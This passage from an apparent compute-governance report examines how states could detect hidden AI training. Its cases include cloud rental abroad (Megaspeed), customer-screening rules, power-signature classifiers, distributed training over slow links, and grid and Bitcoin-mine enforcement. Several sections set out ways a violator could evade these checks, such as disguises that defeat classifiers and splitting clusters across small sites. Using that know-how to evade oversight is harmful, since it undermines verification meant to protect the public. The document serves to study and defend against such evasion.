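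The House Select Committee on the CCP uses the Aolani deal to argue that Chinese companies bypass export controls through the cloud, and notes that the order was about 25 times the value of Aolani's earlier hardware. The committee's report is a partisan source, since Republicans lead the committee and the report urges Congress to pass particular bills. It describes ByteDance as already deploying the 36,000 chips, although the newspaper had reported this as a plan. Its claim that limits on cloud access were "non-existent" is also overstated, given the warning from BIS in May 2025.

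Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024* summarizes a New York Times investigation that describes another planned site, a Malaysian data center called A201. It is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers, and the newspaper expects it to serve a large Chinese technology company.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that data centers abroad would supply about 24 percent of China's computing capacity by the end of the year, and 31 percent a year later (iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026)). Three quarters of those sites are in Southeast Asia. The institute said the amount is hard to measure because providers rarely name their customers. If the estimate is right, a chip balance for Chinese territory would miss nearly a quarter of China's compute.

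### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company under American investigation, grew within two years into Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, part of a Chinese gaming group, and changed its name in March 2023, five months after the first American chip controls. According to Thairath, the group sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023 that company sold Megaspeed to a Singapore shell owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Nvidia gave Megaspeed official status four days later.

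Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) identifies the shell as Swiftdata, incorporated in October 2023. Business filings show that Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. Its revenue rose from zero to $294 million, so it had paying customers. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia imports by November 2025, or around 136,000 chips, more than half of them from the banned Blackwell generation. If half were B200s and the rest matched the H100, they would equal about 240,000 H100s. A single cluster of that size could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in about four months.

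US investigators suspect Megaspeed of giving Chinese companies remote access and letting chips go to China. The Commerce Department opened the case after noticing suspicious activity, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. In May 2025, the department asked Nvidia for sales records. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has announced no charges.

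Megaspeed denies wrongdoing (Asianet Newsable's *US Launches Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Exports*). In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance, but it has not published how many it owns (Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). Nvidia had rejected the claim that Megaspeed had Chinese ties a year earlier (Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*). Malaysia is examining whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, sent any chips onward. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim says there is no evidence that they left the country.

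On November 24, the US government put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist. Four days later, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder. That link is much weaker evidence than a serial number traced from Megaspeed's imports to the building, so the main question about the missing or merely rented chips remains open.

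### Looking behind the tenant

Inspectors looking for a case like this would probably start with the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls a company. Registries alone may mislead them. Megaspeed's filings lead to Tan, but US officials interviewed Huang as chief executive in June 2025. Media reports said she had left the managing director's post in November 2023. When The Straits Times visited Tan's registered home, a relative said he did not live there and was believed to be in China. The office showed no activity. An AFP reporter found that the telephone number on Megaspeed's website belonged to a private home (International Business Times' *Megaspeed International*).

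Comparing a company's chips with its data center capacity depends less on honest paperwork. If half of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were B200s drawing 1.4 kilowatts each and the rest drew one kilowatt each, the company needed about 160 megawatts of IT power. US officials noticed that its imports did not match the capacity it disclosed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. Chips in storage would temporarily cause the same mismatch. The comparison must also account for tenants who move, and Bridge Data Centres, a landlord in Malaysia, has already removed Megaspeed from its sites there.

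Inspectors with access to a provider's contracts could match chips to customers, since every chip should be rented to a named customer, used by the provider or idle. They could then check whether each customer could plausibly afford the chips it rents. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, 36,000 B200s cost about $950 million a year, which ByteDance can pay but a small trading company cannot. This check is weak for small clusters, because 2,900 H100s at $2 per chip per hour cost about $14 million for 100 days, which many ordinary businesses could afford.

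Lenders may know the real customer, because they want to see who will pay the rent before they finance billions of dollars of servers. But large commitments can be speculative. In *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026), a former manager of a Malaysian project says that operators book far more electricity than they yet need, with half reserved for Chinese clients, and accept a penalty if demand never comes.

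Large data transfers help reveal clandestine training only in some cases. Fifteen trillion words or word fragments of text, a generous amount for one training run, take up about 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link carries in 13 hours. A 600-gigabyte finished model takes eight minutes. Transfers of these sizes blend into a data center's ordinary traffic. Five petabytes of video would take 46 days, long enough for a network operator to notice, but a violator could instead carry the data on drives in suitcases.

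### Anonymous companies with nothing to hide

Secrecy about ownership is normal in the data center industry. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes American projects that operate under opaque holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, for as long as possible. If a giant technology company bought land under its own name, it would have to pay more, and competitors would learn its plans. Inspectors who treated every anonymous developer as a suspect would spend most of their time investigating Meta and its rivals.

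Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, found the owners through other documents. Almost every data center has backup diesel generators, which often need a state air permit, and one Texas permit file contained 312 pages on an OpenAI project called Longhorn Data Center. County meetings and investor presentations revealed more names. Three people spent most of a summer finding about 500 projects in the United States, where records are unusually open. An honest owner can also resolve the question by identifying itself to an inspector, in confidence if necessary.

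Public information about data centers is often sparser outside the United States. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, 2026) collected public information on 775 foreign data center projects and could not identify an operator for about 410 of them (53 percent). Most of these are probably unremarkable, and the researchers relied on news articles and announcements, so an inspector with legal powers should do much better.

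### Checks on who the customer is

Since November 19, 2026, a US BIS rule has required a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives a company headquartered in China, or in another restricted country, computing power above a certain threshold. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the speed measure used in the export rules, which equals about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). The rule counts linked data centers together. A cluster at the threshold would need 39 days for a 10^24 FLOP training run and more than a year for a 10^25 FLOP run, so the threshold is low enough to help enforce most proposed training limits, but not MIRI's.

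Chip suppliers have to check who owns or controls a data center's customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), this rule can also apply to chips already installed if the operator later starts serving a restricted customer. BIS presumes that a supplier knows of a forbidden use if the data center withholds information about its customers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data center that refuses to answer therefore loses its chips, whereas a nuclear inspector can usually only report a refusal.

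The rule is weakest against customers who lie. A Chinese company could rent through a firm set up like Megaspeed, whose registered owner is Singaporean, and a provider that checked only the company registry would not see a restricted customer. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see, so a tenant has a reason to describe other work as a recommender system.

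It is also unclear whether the rule will survive in its present form. BIS's claim that the 2023 rule already covered rented computing surprised much of the industry. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the agency's powers to cloud access, apparently because BIS thought it needed them. Congress had not enacted the bill when BIS issued the rule. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), existing providers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licenses, which BIS reviews case by case.

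A narrower rule, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), already requires Chinese buyers of licensed American chips to screen their own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

### Host states outside the agreement

A state that signs an AI agreement can let inspectors into its own territory, but not into clusters in another country, such as Malaysia. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it prosecutes fraud under its own laws. In 2025, when Malaysia looked into reports of Chinese companies using Nvidia chips there, Beijing said it opposed pressure on other countries to restrict cooperation with China, according to Fortune (2025).

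Some host states cooperate anyway, because they want to keep buying chips. The new American rule requires licenses for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Malaysia has told data centers not to host or serve the blacklisted companies. Its trade minister says operators will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, the two figures a verifier would compare first.

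Even if the host country refuses, a party to the agreement still has authority over its own companies and could require them to declare the compute they rent or own abroad and to show inspectors the contracts. Richardson and colleagues argue that governments could also use data center operators as record-keepers and enforcers. In their sample of foreign projects, which ends in 2024, American companies ran 18 percent of the projects, accounting for 48 percent of investment value, and Chinese companies ran 8 percent, accounting for 5 percent. The researchers think the Chinese figures are too low because little information is public.

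Since 1992, the main nuclear supplier countries have had an agreement to sell reactors and fuel only to states that accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material. AI chip makers could likewise require customer checks and access for inspectors as conditions of sale. The one difficult case left would be a site in a state outside the agreement, run by a local operator, with chips from a maker that no member state controls. If the United States and China both joined, such a site could hardly hold a large cluster today, because American and Chinese companies design almost all advanced AI chips. If China stayed out, Huawei would be free to supply one.

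## Hidden training inside declared data centers or spread over many sites

A violator with large declared data centers can train in one of them and report the work as weather modeling, or divide one run among many small sites. It may not need to build a secret data center or rent one abroad.

### How training differs from other work

According to Scher and Thiergart, Yonadav Shavit published an early proposal in 2023 for checking what declared chips compute. The operator would keep a training transcript, containing saved copies of the model along with the data, settings and random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), so that inspectors could repeat parts of the work. Such a transcript contains a developer's most valuable secrets, so researchers have also looked for ways to recognize training from the outside.

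In each training step, the chips run the model forward on a batch of text, work backward to calculate how each parameter should change, then update the parameters. Answering a query needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

On a large cluster, the chips go through this cycle together about once a second. They compute at high power for 55 to 80 percent of the cycle, then exchange results while their power draw falls by about 30 percent. Inference lacks this regular pattern because queries arrive at random and their mix keeps changing. Training chips also send one another data in regular, heavy bursts. The update at the end of a step mostly moves data in and out of memory, which causes a short dip in power.

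### Experiments on recognizing training

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a classifier that distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. For 15 of the 20 types of disguise, it caught at least 90 percent of the hidden training, even when it had not seen that type before. Detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent against the hardest types, which were designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked.

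When several chips trained together, the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training, because the traffic between chips gave it more data. This is encouraging because any large run uses many chips, but the tests used no more than eight. The bigger weakness is that an operator who controls the software can report false readings. Preventing that would require tamper-proof hardware that does not exist yet.

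An inspector's own sensor avoids the problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 GPU. Their classifier was 97 percent accurate on models it was not trained on. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The classifier still detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of them. The fourth, which mixed light fine-tuning with ordinary queries, cut detection to between 48 and 88 percent. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power during the update step raised this to at least 98 percent.

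Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so a new disguise may defeat them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only the permitted work on an H200 and flagged anything that looked different. Scher and Thiergart had suggested this approach. Kimpson's monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, under five kinds of disguise. It also caught all 188 training episodes hidden among queries, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

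The false-alarm rate is only a rough estimate because it is based on one alarm, but at that rate a site with 10,000 monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore single alarms and look for thousands at once, which a large training run should cause. The recording of permitted work could also be sabotaged. When training made up about 5 percent of one part of the recording, the monitor missed one disguised run completely and gave no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips do during the recording.

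A meter on the whole building's power supply needs far less equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, searched for the one-second beat in simulated power data. From five minutes of readings, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. Of the eight disguises they tried, only large variations in the work done per cycle defeated it. With the strongest version of that disguise, 13 percent of runs went undetected for a whole day, and nearly all of those would have stayed undetected however long the meter ran.

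In small tests, a model trained with that disguise needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same quality, which would stretch a 29-day run to 56 days. A government determined to cheat could probably accept this. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that batteries between the chips and the meter could flatten the signal, although a second meter on the batteries would detect it. They have not yet tested the method on a real data center, where some legitimate work, such as processing queries in bulk, may also draw power in a regular pattern.

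Classifiers may also become less useful as AI changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may stop being clearly distinct. Reinforcement learning already makes them harder to separate. The model makes many attempts at tasks, and a classifier could correctly label these as inference but still miss a forbidden improvement to the model.

### Comparing reported work with capacity

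Compute accounting does not depend on recognizing training. Inspectors start with all the time the chips had available and subtract the work they have confirmed:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of confirmed work

An operator passes inspection if the chip-hours that inspectors have not confirmed are too few for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a 10^25 FLOP run takes about 6.9 million at 40 percent utilization. If inspectors confirm a tenth of the month's work, too few chip-hours remain for the run. But a violator can spread the run over more months. The site has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, so inspectors would have to confirm about 92 percent of them to rule out the run. With MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to confirm more than 99 percent.

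An operator can also hide some computing time within confirmed work. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, and the operator can exaggerate how much repetition a job needed.

In principle, a power meter could provide an independent estimate of total computation, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on Nvidia's A100 in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* The energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25, depending mainly on the number format, which the operator chooses. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in its declared format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. This is a theoretical ceiling, but in a real test the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 times the chip's capacity without using more energy than honest work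 could have.

The ceiling falls to 0.34 if inspectors re-run the declared work to measure its energy use and know the chips' clock speed, which they cannot yet observe reliably. It falls to 0.059 with several further restrictions, including an assumption about what kind of work the violator is hiding. Even then, 10,000 A100s could hide about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, more than MIRI's limit. A power meter is therefore much better at detecting the rhythm of training than at measuring the amount of computation.

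### Re-running samples of declared work

Inspectors can test randomly chosen log entries by having a data center that both sides trust repeat the computation and report only whether the result matched. If a third of the logged chip-hours were for invented jobs, ten random samples would include at least one of them with 98 percent probability. If only 1 percent were, inspectors would need about 300 samples, as with the serial numbers in a chip registry. The same check works for jobs unrelated to AI, such as weather simulations.

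A match shows that the job is real, but not that the chips did nothing else. An operator could run a genuine job on 600 chips and log it as using 1,000. Rerunning the job would give the same result, so inspectors also have to estimate how many chips it should have needed. Baker and colleagues list this estimate among the unsolved problems, along with detecting code and data written to fool the check.

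Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than the technology. Re-running a developer's computation requires its code and model, and Scher and Thiergart think governments might come to guard these as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. Both sides would have to believe that the trusted data center leaks nothing. Scher and Thiergart expect such a method to take at least two years to develop.

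Another proposed check needs no access to code. Inspectors would divide a site's chips into groups of, say, 128, and use special network equipment to allow only slow connections between groups. Each group could still answer queries, but the groups could not work together on ordinary training. The check is feasible with existing technology, but it works only as long as large training runs need fast links.

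### Training over slow links

Training runs need fast links because the chips combine their corrections to the model after every step. For a model with 160 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the corrections take up 320 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit data center link carries that in about six seconds, while a 100-megabit internet connection needs about seven hours. A run has many thousands of steps.

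DiLoCo, introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much less frequent. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for perhaps 20 steps. The sites then average their changes and continue from the result. Compression can shrink the changes about 150-fold, cutting the seven-hour transfer to under three minutes. Later versions keep training during the transfer, and a 2026 version also tolerates failed sites and a mix of chip types.

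The main drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them wastes some of the training. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modeled this loss for MIRI and found that it grows with the number of copies and shrinks for larger models. Rahman estimates that with 34 sites of 16 chips each, joined by 100-megabit connections, only 37 percent of the computation would count toward training. The sites could still reach 10^25 FLOP within two years on about $31 million of hardware, roughly three times what a single cluster would cost. None of them would exceed MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters, and their traffic would fit within the slow connections that Scher and Thiergart's check allows.

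Published runs are far behind these projections. As of May 2026, the largest run with a DiLoCo-type method was Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Its chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing, and 146-fold compression caused almost no loss of quality. But the run used less than half of MIRI's limit and about 1/140 of the estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP behind OpenAI's GPT-5. Rahman based the estimates of drift on even smaller experiments, with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. The method clearly works, but its efficiency at 10^26 FLOP is extrapolated from much smaller runs.

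### One cluster in twenty places

In Scher and Thiergart's example, a violator splits 100,000 H100s among twenty sites. At one kilowatt per chip, each site draws about 5 megawatts, and satellite searches become less effective below roughly 10 megawatts. Rahman's model gives an efficiency of 82 percent for 16 sites on 1-gigabit links and 54 percent for 23 sites on 300-megabit links. The table uses 80 and 50 percent as rough bounds, in addition to the usual 40 percent utilization. Larger sites might do better because they have enough memory to train a larger model.

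| Arrangement | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips in one place | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| Twenty linked sites, 80 percent efficiency | 4 days | 36 days | 360 days |
| Twenty linked sites, 50 percent efficiency | 6 days | 58 days | 580 days |
| One 5,000-chip site alone | 58 days | 580 days | 16 years |

At 10^25 FLOP the violator has little reason to link the sites, since any one of them could finish the run in two months. Inspectors enforcing that limit have to find single 5-megawatt sites whether or not distributed training works. Linking matters most at 10^27 FLOP, where it cuts the training time from 16 years to one or two.

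No matter how the violator splits the cluster, the chip balance would still be short by 100,000 H100s, about 15 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. To finish a 10^27 FLOP run in the original 290 days at 50 percent efficiency, the violator would need 200,000 chips, or more if efficiency fell further as it added sites.

Each of the twenty sites also needs its own building, grid connection, cooling system and staff. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, a piece of hardware failed about once every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, each 5,000-chip site would have two or three failures a day, so technicians would have to be close by. If inspectors had an independent 10 percent chance of finding each site, they would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. In practice, a shared supplier or employee could expose several sites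 at once, but an organization that hides one site well may hide all of them well. A violator could also rent some of the sites abroad or do some of the work inside declared data centers. The chips at each site would still train in step, so a power meter there should detect the usual regular swings in power use.

Network traffic is a weak clue to training spread over many sites. Rahman calculates that a 16-chip site needs less than 40 megabits per second, well below an average American household's download speed, and operators encrypt the traffic. Larger sites would exchange more, but still little by data center standards. A violator could avoid the efficiency loss by connecting the sites with dedicated fiber and training in the ordinary way, but those links would be much harder to hide. One published design for joining 23 large data centers needed 4,800 kilometers of cable.

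Rahman considers traffic monitoring and limits on internet speed largely ineffective, and puts more trust in chip registries, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. The paper also recommends registering clusters by their total memory as well as their speed. Each site has to hold a copy of the model or share one with other sites over slow links, so a memory limit would force violators to train smaller models or use many more sites.

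## Electricity use as a sign of hidden compute

A violator can hide a training run's network traffic by spreading the run over many sites, but the chips still use electricity for every computation. At one kilowatt per H100 and 40 percent utilization, a 10^25 FLOP run takes about 7 gigawatt-hours and a 10^27 FLOP run about 700. Training more slowly or at more sites spreads out this energy use, but the total stays roughly the same.

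To use electricity use as evidence of hidden compute, a verifier has to find the data center's load in data that the inspected state may control, then tell it apart from the loads of other heavy electricity users.

### What a cluster's load looks like

Koopmanschap and Barten describe the typical load of a computing site as high, continuous and flat, with little difference between day and night. Offices and shops use much less power at night. AI chips are expensive and go out of date quickly, so owners have good reason to run them around the clock. According to *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026), a single training job can last weeks or months, and its power use changes sharply when it starts, saves its progress, crashes or stops.

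Synchronized training adds much faster swings in power use. Power usually dips by about 30 percent while chips exchange results, but it can fall much further. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI servers, gives the example of a load that falls from 35 megawatts to 7 and back. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes three typical shapes: short dips, alternating bursts and pauses, and a square wave. Power use swings less during inference because smaller groups of servers can share the work. The paper also notes a lack of real-world data on these fluctuations, so nobody yet knows how regularly they appear at the edge of a real site.

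Grid companies have noticed some data centers by changes in their power use. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) lists a case from 2022 and 2023 in which a data center load on the network of Dominion, a Virginia-based utility, oscillated almost 15 times a second. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that about 1.5 gigawatts of data center load in Northern Virginia disconnected within seconds in July 2024 because the equipment was sensitive to voltage changes. A hidden data center with similar equipment might also disconnect during a grid disturbance, so a grid operator could look for large loads that do this and have no obvious owner.

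### What a verifier could ask for

Meter records are the most useful data but require the most cooperation. The utility would hand over each large customer's name, address and hourly consumption. Inspectors could then pick out customers with flat loads above a chosen size, exclude the declared data centers, and ask the rest what they do. A government that controls the utility could delete an account, but the electricity would still flow through the substation that serves it. If the substation supplies much more than its customers' meters record, either someone is stealing power or an account is missing.

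Substation readings are harder to falsify, because electricity flowing into one part of a grid has to come from another. A state that lowered one reading would have to adjust the neighboring ones to match. Inspectors would need data from the grid operator's control room, which governments guard because it would help an attacker. Wasil and colleagues suggest that other states could instead get the data by espionage or place their own measuring devices on the grid.

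Substation power readings might also link several sites that are training one model. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the variation at several substations follows a single common pattern. With three substations, the share is about 0.33 if the loads vary independently and 1 if they move in perfect step. In a simulated grid with three data centers of 200 to 250 megawatts, ordinary cooling cycles alone raised the share to about 0.52. The method flagged 52 percent of the time windows with synchronized loads but also 20.8 percent of the normal ones, and it caught only five of 13 episodes.

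Real hidden sites would be harder to detect. The researchers labeled the episodes using correlations in the same readings, so the test partly compares the method with itself. They also assumed that power jumps when results are exchanged, whereas most other work describes a dip. Readings taken once a second cannot follow a training cycle that lasts about a second, and a 5-megawatt site would be one-fortieth the size of the smallest one they simulated. The method was built to help operators plan reserves, and for verification it is at most a starting point.

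Requests for new grid connections can reveal a site before any chips arrive. A load of tens of megawatts usually needs an engineering study and often new equipment, so the utility learns the site's size and location early. Inspectors would need the utility's list of applications, including rejected and withdrawn ones. Many entries would be speculative, as in Malaysia, where operators book far more power than they need. A violator can avoid applying by taking over an old factory's connection.

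If a site generates its own power, fuel deliveries can be a sign of how much electricity it uses. Gas companies record what flows through their pipelines, but a verifier would need the state to share those records. Deliveries by train, ship or tanker truck are visible from outside, though a verifier has to know which site to watch.

Satellites can photograph lights at night without a country's cooperation, but the images are weak evidence of individual data centers. Data centers have few windows, and a 100-megawatt hall may need no more outdoor lighting than a warehouse. The lights are more useful for comparing regions. Wasil and colleagues point out that economists have used mismatches between energy use and reported growth to suggest that China exaggerated its GDP. A verifier could likewise look for a province whose electricity use grows much faster than its factories, homes and the area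 lit at night.

Satellites can also detect the warm water and vapor plumes of power plants. A verifier can use these to roughly estimate how much electricity a plant generates and compare the estimate with the state's figures. The estimates would be too rough to reveal a small load, but they could show that a supposedly idle plant is running. A data center's own heat is a separate sign of hidden compute.

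### Who else uses power this way

Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The range is a 70 percent confidence interval and probably an undercount, because it leaves out many Chinese sites and data centers that companies run for themselves. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. They average 75 megawatts each, and some reach 500. Aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night.

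A list of this size is manageable. Most of the factories on it ship a product that inspectors can count, and a university or hospital campus is easy to identify. Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to rule out from outside because they are rows of computers and ship nothing, so someone has to go in and look at the machines. Mines are also a convenient disguise for AI clusters. ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that American miners such as CleanSpark and MARA are turning their grid connections into AI data center sites. A mine and the AI cluster that replaced it could look the same from the monthly electricity bill alone.

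The list of suspects grows much longer below 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers draw at least one megawatt, and at that size cold stores, large hotels, supermarkets and telephone exchanges have similar loads. At 100 kilowatts, the United States alone has millions of comparable customers. A cluster that can finish a 10^25 FLOP run in 100 days draws about 3 megawatts, so electricity data could put it on the list but could hardly distinguish it from the other sites.

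### Finding 100 megawatts in a grid

A data center with 100,000 H100s would draw about 100 megawatts, or 0.88 terawatt-hours a year. The table compares this with a country that uses 500 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as Germany, and with a province that uses 20. It assumes that 6 percent of the electricity is lost on the way to customers and that the daily demand forecast is off by 2 percent, which are both plausible for a well-run grid.

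| | Country | Province |
|---|---|---|
| Average load | 57,000 MW | 2,300 MW |
| Hidden load as a share | 0.18 percent | 4.4 percent |
| Normal losses | 3,400 MW | 140 MW |
| Normal forecast error | 1,100 MW | 46 MW |

The cluster's electricity use is less than a tenth of the forecast error in the national figures and about 3 percent of the losses, so no analyst would find it there. In China, which uses about 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, it would be less than 0.01 percent of the total.

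The provincial figures are more promising. If the cluster took its power without a meter, apparent losses would rise from 6 percent to more than 10. If it were metered under a false name, losses would stay the same, but the customer list would include an unfamiliar company using as much electricity as a small city. The demand forecast would be too low after the cluster switched on, but only until forecasters adjusted to the new level, which they would soon do. A violator who added 2 or 3 megawatts a day for a month or so might never cause a visible jump.

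A 3-megawatt cluster would be only 0.13 percent of the province's electricity load, so inspectors would need data on individual customers or the local lines that supply them to find it.

### Illegal Bitcoin mines as a test

Several governments have searched for hidden Bitcoin mines, but nobody has yet searched a country for hidden AI clusters. Miners run specialized computers around the clock to earn new coins, so a mine draws steady power, as an AI cluster does.

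Malaysia's search for illegal crypto mines is the best documented. Mining is legal there if the operator pays taxes and gets electricity legally, but many miners bypass the meter. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, told parliament that it had detected 13,827 suspected illegal mines, according to DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025). It had lost more than $1 billion to such theft since 2020. Between 2022 and May 2026, the authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids, ChinaTechNews reports.

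That is about 25 machines per raid, or about 75 kilowatts at roughly 3 kilowatts per machine, which is less than the draw of 100 H100s. Malaysia has therefore repeatedly found loads of the size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider indistinguishable from outside.

It could do this partly because the miners were stealing electricity. In July 2026, police in the state of Johor found 71 machines in three houses and a shop, all of which had probably been running for only about a month on power tapped before the meter (Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026)). Police and the utility had gathered intelligence on the group. A utility has a strong reason to investigate when it isn't paid for the power it supplies, and it would have had much less reason if the miners had paid their bills.

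The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes other clues to illegal mining. Drones look for unexpected heat, and police use handheld sensors to detect irregular power use. Residents complained about strange bird noises, which turned out to be recordings that miners played to drown out their machines. A summary on TodayOnChain also mentions unusual smart-meter readings. Malaysia's Energy Commission (2022) asked the public to report tampered meters and told landlords to watch their tenants.

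The miners adapted by installing heat shields and moving between empty shops and abandoned houses. One large mine operated in a half-empty shopping mall from early 2022 and was gone by early 2025, after a TikTok video of it went viral.

No one knows how many mines the authorities missed. Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri, a telecoms expert at the University of Malaya, told DW that the $1 billion figure is probably a lower bound because it covers only premises that officials found and inspected. A deputy minister put current losses at RM700 million a year (Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026)). At an assumed price of RM0.45 per kilowatt-hour, that is an average load of nearly 180 megawatts. A load of about this size has persisted for years even though the utility wanted to stop the theft and had full access to its own grid, but it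 was scattered over thousands of addresses.

### Mining in China after the ban

China banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021. Researchers estimate each country's share of mining from the internet addresses of miners in pools, which are groups that combine their computing power and share the earnings. By this estimate, China's share fell to almost zero in July and August and then jumped to 22 percent in September.

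The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners in China could have built so much hidden capacity in a month (*Bitcoin mining*, 2022). More likely, many never stopped and for a time used foreign relay servers to hide their location. If so, the summer's figures for China were too low, and the return in September mostly reflected miners becoming less careful. Relay servers probably also explain why Germany and Ireland had surprisingly high shares without any known large mines. According to the Centre, China's underground miners avoided detection mainly by using off-grid power and small, scattered sites.

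Bitcoin mining in China continued. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put the country's share of global hashrate at 14.1 percent in late 2025, and fabiopempy's *bitcoin hashrate remains concentrated* (2026), a blog that reproduces later figures from the same series, gives 12 percent. Both figures are estimates based on pool data, machine sales and the software that miners install. If the machines use 20 to 30 joules per trillion calculations, the late 2025 share implies a load of 3 to 4 gigawatts, as much as several million H100s would draw.

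This is less encouraging for verifiers than the Malaysian raids, but it may not show that China's government failed to notice. Crypto Valley Journal's *China bans yuan stablecoins and RWA tokenization in new crypto regulation* (2026) attributes the growth to cheap energy in Xinjiang and Sichuan and to surplus solar and wind power. Local officials and power companies with electricity they cannot otherwise sell have a reason to ignore it, which would be a serious problem for an inspector who relied on those officials for data.

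Even reports of enforcement are hard to check. Crypto Valley Journal says that a raid in Xinjiang in January 2026 shut down 400,000 machines using 1.3 gigawatts. *Apakah 'tindakan keras' penambangan terbaru China hanya banyak FUD?*, an Indonesian article on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, traces the 400,000 figure to a post on X. It adds that most of the largest declines in computing power at the time were in North American pools, and that most pools had nearly recovered by December 18.

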